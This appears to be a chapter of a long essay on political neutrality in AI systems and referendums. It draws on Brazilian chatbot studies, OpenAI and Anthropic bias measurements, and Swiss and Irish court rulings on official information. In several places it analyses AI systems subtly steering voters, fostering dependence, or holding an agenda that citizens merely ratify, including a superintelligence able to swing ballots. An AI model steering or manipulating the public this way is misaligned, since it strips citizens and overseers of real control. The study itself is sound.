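A chatbot can obey a ban on recommendations and still treat candidates differently. Just before Brazil voted in October, Caparroz (2026) reported in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* on a survey of AI tools by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university and research institute. The tools recommended no candidate, but 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro named Lula first.

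Caparroz cautions that this is not a sign of political preference. Lula was the sitting president, and a poll reported by Terra had him ahead 39% to 30%, so a writer with no opinion might well have mentioned him first. Such a writer might also have used alphabetical order, which would have put Bolsonaro first. Listing candidates by poll standing also gives the leader a little more prominence, which could help him stay ahead.

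The survey did not measure whether the order changed any votes. But developers could easily remove the difference by having the chatbot put each name first in half its answers, and an inspector could check this by counting how often each name came first. Each reader would still see one name before the other, but across the country the effects should roughly cancel out.

The order of points is easier to balance than most other features of an answer. The system could reverse the order of its points about the energy network for half the population, but varying the space it gives each point would make half the answers worse.

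### How companies and governments define neutrality

In August 2026 OpenAI filed a compliance plan, *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), with the Brazilian court. The plan relies on several layers of protection instead of a single election filter. The company trains ChatGPT not to pursue an agenda, steer people through selective emphasis or omission, or avoid subjects merely because they are politically sensitive. Its policies prohibit users from mass-producing campaign messages. Automated classifiers look for violations, and staff review some cases. OpenAI also accepts no political advertising.

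Most of these measures describe aims. In the plan, OpenAI describes what it trains ChatGPT to do, and concedes that the same prompt can produce different answers and that the safeguards do not eliminate every risk. OpenAI had likewise told AFP that ChatGPT was "trained not to favour candidates", in response to a test in which the chatbot had ranked them. A chatbot can be trained this way and still rank candidates, because training influences a model's behaviour without fully determining it.

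The plan also leaves a gap for material from other companies' apps, which ChatGPT can display. OpenAI says that those companies are responsible for any candidate rankings or voting recommendations in that material. A voter who reads such a ranking inside ChatGPT may not notice that it came from another company. A superintelligence could similarly follow a neutrality rule in its own statements while choosing which outside opinions people see.

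OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a way to measure political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A language model scored the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and declining to engage without good reason. Answers to emotionally charged prompts scored worst.

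OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real use and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. That figure includes answers about recipes and computer code, so the rate among political answers must be higher. If a service answered 2 billion messages a day, nearly 200,000 of those answers could be biased even at an overall rate below 0.01%. A reader could recognise the faults on OpenAI's list in a single answer, but a small, consistent lean might appear only across thousands.

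Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares a chatbot's answers to the same request made from opposing political positions, such as two essays that each defend one party's health policy. A model judges whether the two answers are equally thorough and engaged. Across 1,350 pairs, Anthropic's models scored 94% and 95% for even-handedness, close to Google's and xAI's models and above OpenAI's GPT-5 (89%) and Meta's Llama 4 (66%). All of these models are now old, and the main judge was Anthropic's own model.

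Paired requests are good at exposing a chatbot that writes a passionate essay for one side and a grudging one for the other. They would probably miss the habit of naming Lula first, because it appears in answers to questions that take no side. The Dutch failure mostly harmed parties outside the leading two, so it would also be hard to find with pairs drawn from two-party American politics.

A presidential order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires language models sold to United States federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgements in a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to put the truthfulness and neutrality requirements into their contracts.

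The rule covers developers' aims, with an exception for transparency, so a developer whose model leaned to one side by accident would not have broken it. The order also shows how hard it is to define neutrality without taking a position. Its example of an ideological dogma is "DEI", or diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, which many of the president's opponents support. Under popular command, citizens would set the standard instead of a president. They might well ask the system to explain the options, and a standard that covered only aims would not cover the system's accidental leanings.

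### When users ask the AI to decide

Neutrality rules assume that people want information and will make up their own minds. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users were giving up their own judgement. It looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really theirs, or act in ways that did not reflect their values. In some, Claude gave a definitive moral verdict on another person, or wrote an entire personal message that the user seemed to send unchanged.

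Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, mostly on personal subjects such as relationships. They became more common over the period studied. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them, so training a model on those ratings could make the problem worse.

The study shows that some people want a verdict more than a balanced list. It did not measure votes, however, and someone who asks an AI to judge her boyfriend may still make her own decision about an energy network. A citizen who wants a verdict may respond to a neutral answer by rewording her question until the system gives an opinion, as chatbots in Brazil sometimes did. If the system stays neutral, she might turn to a friend, a newspaper or a chatbot with looser rules. The neutrality rule would then have changed who influenced her without making her more independent.

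A voter might also treat a balanced answer as a recommendation. Theo Araujo, a communication researcher who worked on the Dutch survey, told AFP that voters probably assume chatbots are neutral and so read their answers less critically.

### Equal treatment of unequal evidence

Parties often disagree about facts as well as values. Suppose the yes campaign says that the network will lower bills within a year, while every serious forecast shows them rising for eight years. An answer that gave each claim three sentences would treat the campaigns equally but mislead the citizen. Fisher and colleagues call this "both-sidesism" and note that the quality of available information can differ between political viewpoints. A developer who insists on balance might have to include worse information from one side.

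A model could get full marks for even-handedness on Anthropic's paired essays and still answer badly when a user asks whether a policy works. Two equally thorough essays are a reasonable response if she asks for the best case that the policy works and then for the best case that it fails. But if she asks whether it works, she needs to know which case has better evidence.

In Brazil, the most serious errors in Ekō's test were factual. According to Meta AI, former president Jair Bolsonaro, Flávio's father, had been neither convicted nor jailed, although he had been convicted over an attempted coup. Diário da Região considered such distortions a bigger problem than recommendations that matched a voter's profile. The correct answer could easily hurt Flávio's campaign, so a rule against disfavouring a candidate needs an exception for true and relevant facts.

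Whether Brazil's voting machines are reliable is also a factual question that has become partisan. The electoral court barred Jair Bolsonaro from office for spreading false information about the voting system. Mori (2026) reports in *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo* that a study by the research centre InternetLab found AI tools had reinforced distrust in the system. A chatbot could reinforce distrust without stating anything false, by giving an unsupported allegation of fraud the same space as the evidence against it.

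Under a better standard, the system would apply the same tests to every claim, whichever side it helped, but would not have to treat the sides' conclusions equally. The tests would include how the data were gathered and whether earlier forecasts by the same method had come true. This is closer to what philosophers call procedural neutrality. If the evidence on bills favoured a no vote, a neutral answer would favour no on that point and leave the citizen to decide how much bills mattered compared with the forest.

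Inspectors could test for this by inventing two studies of an unfamiliar policy, one careful and one careless. In half of the trials, they would tell the system that the careful study came from the left, and in the other half that it came from the right. The system should judge each study by its quality. It would fail if it trusted the careful study less when it was attributed to the right, even if its answers gave each side the same number of sentences.

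This test works best when inspectors can tell good evidence from bad. Where experts are divided, someone must decide how much disagreement makes a question open. If that threshold is too low, the system will present two sides of almost anything, as Claude's cautious answers about human rights suggest. If it is too high, the system may present a majority opinion as settled and hide a minority view that later turns out to be right. Inspectors could check whether a superintelligence was consistent, but they might often be unable to check whether it was correct.

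Public opinion could provide a different standard of neutrality. Borges and Borges measure the bias of language models by comparing their answers with a national survey of Brazilian voters, rather than with an abstract left–right scale or tests designed for English-speaking countries. This avoids relying on an American idea of the political centre. The method suits questions of value better than questions of fact, because a majority can be wrong about bills. It would also become less useful as people relied more on the system. If the system's advice had moved the public towards yes, its lean would look like the centre of opinion in a later survey.

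Citizens could instead decide in advance how the system should handle disputed facts. For example, they could vote on how much independent experts must agree before the system stops presenting a claim as unsettled. They would still rely on the system to explain the choice, but if they voted when no ballot on the network was due, most of them would not know which side the rule would help.

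## Laws on official neutrality and on silence before a vote

A government that holds a referendum is in much the same position as the system. It usually knows more about the proposal than anyone else, has to explain it to voters, and will carry out their decision. It may also want a particular result. Courts in Switzerland and Ireland have had to decide what a government may tell voters before a referendum. Other countries have tried to keep officials, campaigners or pollsters quiet just before a vote.

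### A wrong number in Switzerland

Article 34 of the Swiss constitution protects citizens' freedom to form opinions as well as to vote. They must be able to form their opinions as freely and completely as possible, and a result counts only if it reliably expresses their free will. Since 2009 a statute has also required the federal government to inform voters completely, objectively, transparently and proportionately. Officials may still take a side. LawInside's *L'intervention de la SUVA dans la campagne sur le référendum* describes a 2019 ruling that allowed two public insurance bodies to publish papers supporting the surveillance of claimants, because the papers did not mislead anyone.

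On 28 February 2016 the Swiss voted on an initiative to end the "marriage penalty", the extra tax that some married couples pay compared with unmarried couples on the same income. The official booklet said that the penalty affected about 80,000 couples with two incomes, as well as many pensioners. *Swiss court overturns result of 2016 marriage tax referendum over misleading claims* (Kennedy, 2019) reports that most people had expected the initiative to pass. It lost by 55,072 votes, with 49.2% in favour. Most cantons accepted it, so it failed only on the national popular vote.

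In June 2018 the government corrected the figure to about 454,000. The Local's *Tax penalty for married couples* (2018) reports that the tax department had left out couples with children. The estimate of about 250,000 pensioner couples did not change, so the total rose to roughly 704,000.

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court annulled the vote in April 2019 in *1C_338/2018* (2019). It objected to how officials had produced and presented the number, as well as to the size of the error. The booklet presented an estimate as fact, and words like "about" suggested only that the number had been rounded. The estimate also relied on data from 2001, which officials knew to be out of date. The court held that if they could not produce a better number, they should have left it out or warned voters that it was unreliable. The tax department had included the missing families when it calculated the cost of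 the reform, so voters were comparing the full cost with a fraction of the people who would benefit.

The government had no obvious motive for misleading voters. Burger and Schaub (2019), in *«Ohrfeige» für den Bundesrat*, explain that it had originally recommended the initiative and stopped only after parliament opposed it. They also cite a newspaper report that officials had reached a newer estimate of 140,000 before the vote but withheld it to avoid unsettling voters.

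Swiss courts cannot normally review the government's official explanations of a ballot. The court could consider this case because only the administration had the data. Opponents can answer a bad argument during a campaign, but nobody outside the government could have recounted the couples. Citizens would likewise be unable to check a forecast of their bills if only the system could make one.

When a fault comes to light long after a vote, the court weighs its seriousness and the closeness of the result against people's need to rely on settled law. Here the result was close, and annulling it would disturb very little because the no vote had not changed any law. It is unclear whether the right number would have changed the result. The initiative also defined marriage as a union between a man and a woman, and a survey analysis cited by Burger and Schaub concluded that the initiative would probably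 have passed without that clause. The judges replied that a survey could not establish what had persuaded each voter. They required only a serious possibility that the error had decided the vote.

The annulment never led to a second vote because the sponsors withdrew the initiative in February 2020, which the court allowed (Swiss Federal Supreme Court, *Initiative « Pour le couple et la famille »*, 2020). Voters ended the penalty in March 2026, when 54.3% approved separate taxation for each spouse (SwissCommunity, *Vote of confidence for public broadcaster*).

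The court was less willing to intervene once a reform had taken effect. In December 2024 it refused to annul a 2022 vote on pensions, despite an error in the official financial forecasts. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *1C_487/2024* (2024) holds that the error was too small to justify annulment, which would also conflict with legal certainty. The reform had raised value-added tax and women's retirement age, and The Swiss Times' *Voting complaints have no chance before the Federal Supreme Court* (2024) reports that the judges thought the consequences of undoing it would be hardly manageable.

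By the same reasoning, a court could annul a no vote in the network ballot with little disruption. A yes vote produced by a false forecast would be harder to annul, because the pylons might already be standing by the time anyone found the mistake. The faster the system built them, the less likely a court would be to annul the vote.

An annulment can still lead to a different result. In 1983 the district of Laufental voted by 56.7% against moving from the canton of Bern to Basel-Landschaft. The Swiss court annulled the vote in 1988 because Bern's government had interfered in the financing of the campaign. When the district voted again in 1989, a narrow majority chose to move, though opinion may have changed for other reasons in the six years between the votes.

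### Public money in Ireland

In 1995 the Irish government planned to spend £500,000 on a campaign for a yes vote in a referendum to legalise divorce. Patricia McKenna, a Green politician, sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in her favour by four to one a week before polling day. The judgments, published in The Irish Reports as *Patricia McKenna, Plaintiff, v. An Taoiseach and Others, Defendants (No. 2)* (1995), rest mainly on equality, because the government was using taxes paid by all citizens to help one side defeat the other.

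Justice Susan Denham saw no difference in principle between spending £500,000 and spending £50 million, and Justice Hugh O'Flaherty did not accept that mild advertising was harmless. Ministers could still campaign for a yes vote and give interviews. Denham added that the government kept its right and duty to explain the proposal and to deal with emergencies. The dissenting judge, Séamus Egan, argued that the constitution did not prohibit the spending.

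A rule about money is fairly easy to enforce, because a court can trace a payment to an advertising agency. The rule would do little to restrain the system, which can favour the network in its answers without spending more money.

The divorce amendment passed by about 9,000 votes. In 1996 the Supreme Court refused to overturn the result because the challenger had not proved that the unlawful campaign had affected it.

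After the McKenna ruling, temporary commissions began to publish the arguments on both sides of each referendum. A 1998 law created a Referendum Commission, which had to explain the proposal and present the case for and against it fairly. Presenting both sides could be awkward when hardly anyone opposed the proposal. The Irish Times' *State spends £0.75m to put two sides* describes a referendum in which the state spent £750,000 presenting both sides, although only 18 people had submitted objections. McKenna's barrister said that the court had not required this.

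In December 2001, Parliament removed the duty to present both sides. According to the Oireachtas' *Referendum Bill, 2001* (2001), a record of the Senate debate, the minister complained of an "almost sterilised format" that gave equal weight to arguments of unequal merit. A parliamentary committee had objected that voters received two lists of arguments but no way to judge how much each mattered. The minister also pointed to low turnouts and to the more than 100,000 spoilt ballots in a 1999 referendum on local government.

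The case against the old commission was open to dispute. Of the people who read its material on two referendums in 1998, 62% rated it highly for balance and fairness, and 53% for usefulness in deciding how to vote. An opposition senator blamed the spoilt papers on voters having to fill in several ballots at once. In the other house, a deputy defended the commission as a check on bogus arguments, which both sides had used in recent campaigns (Oireachtas, 2001).

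The government's motives were also in dispute. It rushed the bill through both houses in a day, six months after voters had rejected the European Union's Nice Treaty. In *The Jordan petition on Ireland's referendum act*, Coughlan recalls a politician from the governing party telling him after a debate on the treaty that they would "fix that Stalinist body". Coughlan is not neutral, since he campaigned against the treaty, but a government that has just lost a vote has a reason to weaken whoever publicised the other side's case. The commission kept its duty to explain proposals until an Electoral Commission replaced it.

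In 2012 a minister broke the McKenna rule without asking anyone to vote yes. The Department of Children and Youth Affairs used its €1.1 million budget for a referendum on children's rights to produce a website, a booklet and advertisements. Mark McCrystal, a Dublin engineer, objected to a Facebook "Like" button on the website, and The Journal reports that the department deleted it. He then challenged the rest of the campaign in court and won two days before the vote.

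Murray (2012), in one of the judgments in *McCrystal v The Minister for Children and Youth Affairs*, explains that publicly funded information must be "fair, equal and impartial". The department's material used slogans such as "Protecting children" and "Supporting families", implying that anyone who voted no was failing to do either. It also left out the opponents' view that the amendment was unnecessary and might weaken existing protection for families.

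The evidence showed that officials had acted in good faith and taken great care to comply with the law, but Murray held that their intentions did not decide the case. He also gave little weight to testimony from each side's experts on political communication, because the court could read the material itself. The Irish test therefore does not require a court to determine what an adviser is trying to do or how many votes it changes, which are the questions that make neutrality hard to verify. A court could apply the test to the system's answers without knowing how its developers had trained it.

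The ruling had little practical effect. The court declined to order the state to remedy the problem, and the vote went ahead (The Irish Times' *Children's referendum set to proceed despite court ruling*). The amendment passed with 58% in favour on a turnout of 33.5% (vLex's *Joanna Jordan v Minister for Children and Youth Affairs and Others*). Joanna Jordan challenged the result, but the Supreme Court upheld it, finding that the campaign had not materially affected the public's decision (PILA's *Irish Supreme Court upholds Children's Referendum* (2015)).

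### Why the courts could act

The judges in both countries were independent of the governments they ruled against, and the people who sued had their own reasons to look for faults. The Swiss complainant, for example, had voted for the initiative. Political parties and newspapers also followed these votes closely. Under popular command, rivals like these could still exist, but they might depend on the system to tell them whether they had a case.

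In Ireland an ordinary citizen could see what was wrong by reading the booklet, but outsiders did not find the Swiss error. The Swiss government announced it more than two years after the vote, while working on another tax reform, and only then could anyone sue. An honest system that discovered such a mistake would presumably announce it too. But if the system missed the mistake, citizens would have no independent count to compare with its own.

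BreakingNews.ie reports that in the McCrystal case Denham, by then Chief Justice, questioned whether it was wise to ask the minister promoting a referendum to publish neutral information about it. The system would be in a similar position four years after the original network ballot, when citizens asked it whether its own work had gone well. Having a separate system judge the work would address Denham's concern, provided the second system did not share the first one's errors.

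The number of conversations would also make it difficult for courts to judge them. A lower court in the McCrystal case worried that judges would have to examine "each and every scrap" of official information. Murray thought judges could assess the overall thrust of a booklet and a website without examining every scrap. Forty million private conversations have no single text for a judge to assess, so a court would have to rely on a large random sample.

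Part of the Swiss standard would be easier to apply. A rule could require the system to label each figure as a measurement or an estimate, and to state its uncertainty and when the data were collected. Inspectors could often check these statements even if they couldn't produce a better forecast themselves.

### Laws that impose silence

A Swiss initiative called "Popular sovereignty without government propaganda" would have limited the government to one short statement to voters during campaigns, given by the responsible minister. Every canton and a large majority of voters rejected it, and the government's duty to inform people objectively came into force instead.

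In the United Kingdom, section 125 of the Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000 stops ministers and publicly funded bodies from publishing material about a referendum during the 28 days before the vote. The government can still publish before that period. In April 2016 it began sending households a leaflet in favour of remaining in the European Union, more than a month before the restrictions began. The Act also exempts material that officials provide to people who ask for it. A ban with that exemption would barely affect the system, because most of what it tells citizens is a reply to a question.

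Other laws silence campaigners and the press. In *Mills v Alabama* (1966), a newspaper editor had published an editorial on election day urging readers to vote for a new form of city government. Alabama had made this a crime in order to prevent last-minute accusations that nobody had time to answer. The United States Supreme Court struck down the law as applied to the editorial. It pointed out that people could still make an accusation the night before, and the law then made it a crime to reply on election day.

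This weakness became apparent in Slovakia in September 2023, when a fake recording circulated during the legal silence period just before the election. In it, a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The silence rules made it harder to respond, although nobody has shown that the recording decided the result.

Canada used to ban publishing opinion polls in the last three days of a federal campaign. The Supreme Court struck down the ban by five votes to three in *Thomson Newspapers v Canada* (1998). The government worried that a misleading poll might appear too late for anyone to correct it. The majority did not think this justified keeping every poll from voters, and preferred a rule requiring publishers to disclose how their polls were conducted. Parliament later adopted such a rule and banned only the release of new polls on election day.

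Disclosing the method helps voters recognise a bad poll, but it does not help if the system's forecasts come true because people act on them. Banning the system's forecasts would be easier to justify than most polling blackouts. The Canadian judges recognised that polls help people vote tactically when there are several parties. But a yes-or-no ballot on a network leaves little room for tactics, and a citizen who doesn't know which side is ahead can still learn everything about the forest and her bills.

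For its 2026 election, Brazil banned publishing, republishing or boosting AI-altered content on social media from 72 hours before the 4 October vote until 24 hours after it, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Election A.I. Rules Tighten but Leave Key Gaps*. Campos Thomaz Advogados' *Brazil's Electoral Court Approves New Rules for the Use of AI* (2026) describes the ban more narrowly, as focused on material that uses the image, voice or statements of candidates or public figures. In Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *TSE defende integridade do voto e regras rígidas para IA* (2026), Justice Dias Toffoli says the silence period was meant to reduce the risk of deceptive content. A separate rule banned using bots to boost campaign content at any time, even if the content was true.

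Experts quoted by The Rio Times doubted that anyone could enforce the silence. Fernando Neisser, a professor of electoral law, asked how Instagram could detect fakes that even the federal police struggled to identify. The rules were also unclear about private messages on WhatsApp and Telegram, where much of Brazil's political content circulates, and a chatbot's reply to one voter is even more private. The rule covered what people published, so it probably did not stop a chatbot from explaining a candidate's tax plan on the eve of the vote, though the court's ban on recommending candidates still applied.

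### Chatbots that decline election questions

Some companies have voluntarily restricted what their chatbots say about elections. In 2024 Google limited the election questions that Gemini would answer and referred people to its search engine. In mid-2024, neither Gemini nor Microsoft's Copilot would answer even the settled question of who had won the 2020 American presidential election. OpenAI took a narrower approach. ChatGPT sent Americans who asked how to vote to an official website but still discussed politics.

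By 2026 such refusals were far from universal. Gemini itself had ranked candidates in Brazil, and OpenAI's policy was not to avoid subjects just because they were politically sensitive. The companies had commercial reasons to avoid both embarrassing answers and useless ones. They could also refuse knowing that people had other places to look, which voters who command a superintelligence may not have.

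### What silence does to votes and knowledge

Ireland offers some weak evidence that official silence leaves voters worse informed. The Irish Times' *McKenna judgment did not prevent effective campaign* attributes the low turnout and many spoilt votes in a referendum on cabinet confidentiality to the government's failure to explain it. After voters rejected the Nice Treaty, a former Chief Justice similarly blamed the McKenna ruling for a dull campaign that only the no side had pursued with any energy. The Irish Times' *Supreme Court was right in McKenna ruling* recounts his view and disagrees with it. Both articles are opinion pieces, and the obscure subject of the cabinet confidentiality referendum could also explain its low turnout.

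An experiment on social media provides better evidence of what happens when people lose a source of information. The economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow and their colleagues had some American Facebook users deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. This had almost no effect on turnout or political polarisation, and no significant effect on an overall measure of knowledge. The users seemed to know less about general news, but they may have believed less misinformation. Deactivation may have cut Donald Trump's vote slightly, though the evidence for this fell short of the researchers' own standard. These people could still turn to television, newspapers and friends, so losing a source that almost everyone relied on could have a much larger effect.

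In the Californian experiment on ballot measures, the advantage voters gained from a chatbot had disappeared a week later, when they could no longer consult it. If citizens used the system the same way, even a one-week blackout could erase most of what they had learned from it.

The effects of persuasion seem to outlast a short blackout. In the British experiments of 2025, roughly 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the effect faded at a constant rate, a 10-point shift would still be about 9 points after a three-day blackout and 4 points after a month, and would take about two and a half months to fall to 1 point. It may last even longer, because in the later contests with debaters about 15% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. A short blackout could therefore make citizens less informed while leaving most of the system's earlier influence in place.

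### A blackout on a system that governs all year

A blackout long enough to weaken that influence would make the system unavailable for most of the year. Switzerland holds up to four rounds of national votes a year. With four rounds, a month of silence before each would make the system unavailable for four months of the year, and two and a half months of silence would raise that to ten.

Limiting the silence to the subjects on the ballot could still rule out much everyday help. The Swiss government's *Popular vote on 8 March 2026* (2026) lists cash, public broadcasting, climate spending and taxation as the subjects of that day's vote. A system that avoided all four could hardly help anyone with a household budget. If citizens could propose new ballots at any time, the system also could not identify in advance which answers would bear on a future vote.

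Early voting makes a silence even harder to time. The New Zealand Electoral Commission's *Rules once voting starts and on election day* gives campaigns guidance for advance voting places as well as for election day. To cover everyone who votes early, a silence would have to begin before advance voting opened, so it would last much longer than one that began just before polling day.

The system would also keep acting during the silence. It could finish a popular section of the network, and the new jobs or lower bills would influence voters. To prevent this, the blackout would have to cover major works too. Some countries have a similar convention that governments avoid large new commitments before an election. But pausing construction costs money and annoys people waiting for power, which could also influence the vote.

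Silence before a vote would not undo the system's earlier influence on opinion. Suppose its answers have leaned slightly towards yes for four years. When it falls silent, the yes side keeps the supporters it has gained, and opponents can no longer question the system that helped to persuade those supporters. People would still discuss the network with friends, most of whom would be repeating what the system had told them earlier. Others would turn to campaigners, or to foreign AI systems that did not observe the blackout.

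An emergency would put citizens in an even worse position. Three days before Spain's 2004 general election, bombs on trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The government blamed Basque separatists, while the evidence increasingly pointed to Islamist extremists. Officials announced the first arrests on the eve of the vote, when Spanish law forbids campaigning. The public urgently needed to know who had carried out the attack, and the answer also bore directly on how people would vote.

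Something similar could happen if a storm brought down part of the energy network two days before the ballot. People would need to know which cables were dangerous and when power would return. They would also want to know whether a design fault had caused the failure. A safety exception would let the system answer the first two questions, but whether it would cover the third is unclear. If the system decided what counted as an emergency, it could choose which news to release during the silence period.

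### Banning advice but not information

A narrower rule would let the system answer factual questions but stop it from saying how to vote or which option was better. This would avoid the worst effects of a total blackout, because the citizen could still find out that bills would probably rise for eight years, and the system could correct a false report on the morning of the vote.

The rule would remove much less influence, though, because the system would still choose which facts to mention. Facts can also be hard to separate from advice. "Batteries would do part of the job more cheaply" is a factual claim, but to someone who cares mostly about cost it sounds like advice to vote no. A total blackout would be easier for inspectors to police, because any reply about the network would break it.

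Neither rule deals with all the system's influence. A total blackout prevents new influence, good or bad, during the silence but preserves whatever came before. A ban on advice lets the system go on influencing people while it informs them, but it also lets them discover that something it told them earlier was wrong. The ban on advice seems better, since a public that commands the system needs correct information more than it needs a brief silence before a vote. This ban would be most useful to citizens who would otherwise just follow the system's recommendation.

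The Irish experience suggests a way to make the narrower rule easier to enforce. Some months before a ballot, an independent commission could prepare a single text on the network with the system's help, let both campaigns challenge it, and then publish it. For the last few weeks before the vote, the system would answer questions about the ballot only from that text, much as the Californian chatbot answered only from the state's voter guide. A court could then read the text as Murray read the booklet. The system could propose corrections, but the commission would have to approve them and publish them to everyone at the same time.

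This arrangement would not undo earlier influence, and the commission might still rely on the system to explain the forecasts. It would also serve some citizens badly. A woman who wanted to know whether the network would keep her father's oxygen machine running in a storm might find nothing about it in the text. The system could pass her question to the commission, but she might have to vote before she got an answer.

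## Whether popular command turns into ratification

Suppose the system's conduct favours the energy network over local batteries, and 54% of citizens vote for the network. Their vote may have been an order, or it may have been ratification, meaning that they only approved the system's agenda. Which it was depends on how they would have voted if the facts had been the same but the system's conduct had favoured batteries. It was an order if a majority would still have chosen the network, and ratification if a majority would have chosen batteries just as readily.

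A large majority does not prove whether the public is commanding the system or only ratifying its choices. Ninety per cent of citizens might approve the system's plan for clean drinking water, and might still have rejected any plan that put the water at risk. A comparison between how people voted and how they would otherwise have voted must also hold the facts fixed, because voters who would have rejected the plan on learning that it was unsafe are responding to evidence, as they should.

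### An agenda without ambitions

A system that wants nothing for itself can still have an agenda, in the sense that its conduct tends to promote certain outcomes. Training could produce one. If the people who rated the system's answers liked clear plans, the system might favour one big network over thousands of scattered batteries, because the network is easier to describe as a plan. A default setting, such as the length of a forecast, could also produce an agenda, even if the developer who chose it was not thinking about energy. Forecasting over thirty years instead of ten makes pylons look better than batteries, because pylons cost a lot at first but last for decades.

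The system's makers might also have taught it to treat growing demand for electricity as inevitable, since their own computers use so much. Earlier orders also influence the system. Once citizens have voted for cheap power, it will compare every later proposal by its cost, even when the ballot is about the forest.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seeking power. It holds that these institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions depend on human work. If AI replaces that work, the second reason disappears and the first becomes weaker. The paper concludes that making each system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this. Its argument is speculative and includes no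 measurements, but it describes how a country could drift towards an outcome nobody chose even if every AI system followed its instructions.

### Manufactured will

The suspicion that voters approve what others have prepared for them is much older than AI. The economist Joseph Schumpeter (2006) argued in *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, a chapter first published in 1942, that politicians and interest groups can shape and even create the will of the people. He called the result a "manufactured will" and wrote that it was "the product and not the motive power of the political process".

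Schumpeter compared political persuasion with advertising. Even the prettiest advertisement can't sell a bad cigarette forever, because smokers find out what it tastes like. Voters seldom get such a test. They can't try out two foreign policies, and even when they can see the results of a decision, those results are hard to interpret. Schumpeter also thought that the facts that reach voters are almost always selected for a purpose, and he called correct but selective information "an attempt to lie by speaking the truth".

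The groups he had in mind all wanted something, so the remark about lying does not fit an honest system. The rest of his argument applies wherever the public's will is easy to shape. But he thought people have fairly definite wishes about their families, jobs and towns, and react quickly when a policy affects their own money. He also admitted that these genuine wishes come from past influences, including propaganda, which makes it hard to say where manufacture begins. Asking whether voters would have followed a different agenda avoids that difficulty, because it doesn't require a will that nobody has influenced.

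Votes may also fail to reveal some of the system's power. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes argued that winning open disputes is only the most visible kind of power. People can also keep a question off the agenda or, in what he called power's third dimension, shape what others want so that they never raise it. Lukes discussed the political scientist Matthew Crenson's research on two neighbouring cities in Indiana. East Chicago acted against air pollution in 1949. Gary, which depended on a single steel company, waited until 1962, even though the company did little to oppose action openly.

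Under popular command, citizens might never propose a ballot on using less electricity, because every answer they had read took rising demand for granted. There would then be no vote to examine, and no losing side to complain. Lukes's argument is hard to apply, however, because someone must say what people would have wanted otherwise. He appealed to what they would choose if free of the power in question, but nobody can observe that for citizens who grew up with the system.

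### Replies from democratic theory

The political theorist Lisa Disch thinks this kind of criticism expects the wrong thing from democracy. In a 2022 interview with Democracy Paradox, *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership*, she says that representatives do shape opinion and that democracy needs them to. In the 1970s, for example, people who worried about lead in petrol persuaded Americans who had not been worrying about it to pay more for unleaded. She argues that if politicians waited for people to organise themselves, they would mostly hear from the rich, who organise most easily when their property is under threat.

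Disch describes a "constituency paradox", in which we want to control our representatives and also want them to be creative. They are supposed to defer to our wishes while trying to change those wishes. She still objects to manipulation. Her example is the preparation for the Iraq War, when leaders who had already decided to fight staged a search for weapons to win public support. The system would be manipulating the public in the same way if it held a public inquiry into batteries after committing to pylons.

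Honesty is only part of what Disch asks for. In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, Disch (2011) proposes to judge representation by its "reflexivity", roughly how far a political system as a whole leads people to question and contest what others claim on their behalf. In human politics, rival parties do this, as do movements such as Occupy Wall Street, which Disch credits with changing how Americans talk about inequality. A country advised by a single superintelligence would have far fewer occasions for contest, so her defence of politicians who shape public preferences does not automatically cover it.

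Philip Pettit argues that people can be interfered with and still be free if they control whoever interferes. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he imagines a drinker who gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells the friend to return it only at a day's notice. If the drinker asks for the key tonight and the friend refuses, the friend interferes with him but does not dominate him, because the drinker set the terms. Citizens could likewise order the system to remind them of long-term drawbacks whenever they ask about a short-term benefit.

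But Pettit adds that the people's control must not depend on anyone else's goodwill. Suppose the friend could always talk the drinker out of giving notice. The drinker would then get his key back only if the friend chose to keep quiet. By this standard, a system that could swing any ballot would have taken control from the voters even if it never used that ability. Pettit's account therefore resolves the complaint that voters have been influenced, but it supports a more serious complaint about how much the system could do.

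Deliberative democrats welcome influence for a different reason. They think people who govern themselves ought to change their minds. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, describe legitimate decisions as the result of reasoned exchange among free and equal citizens. They cite studies of organised forums in which people learned facts, recognised concerns they had overlooked and became readier to accept results they had opposed. A citizen who changes her vote because her neighbour explained what the forest means to him still controls her vote.

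Enríquez and colleagues want AI to help with this by summarising, translating and moderating, without reaching conclusions for people. They also want language models kept separate from formal decisions. Popular command makes that impossible, because the system that explains the network would also build it. Their view still suggests a test, in which two assemblies discuss the network with equally honest advisers, one whose conduct favours pylons and one whose conduct favours batteries. If both assemblies reached the same conclusion, the arguments probably decided the matter. If each chose the option its adviser's conduct favoured, its members would have ratified an agenda, even if they had reasoned well.

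### How far human leaders move their voters

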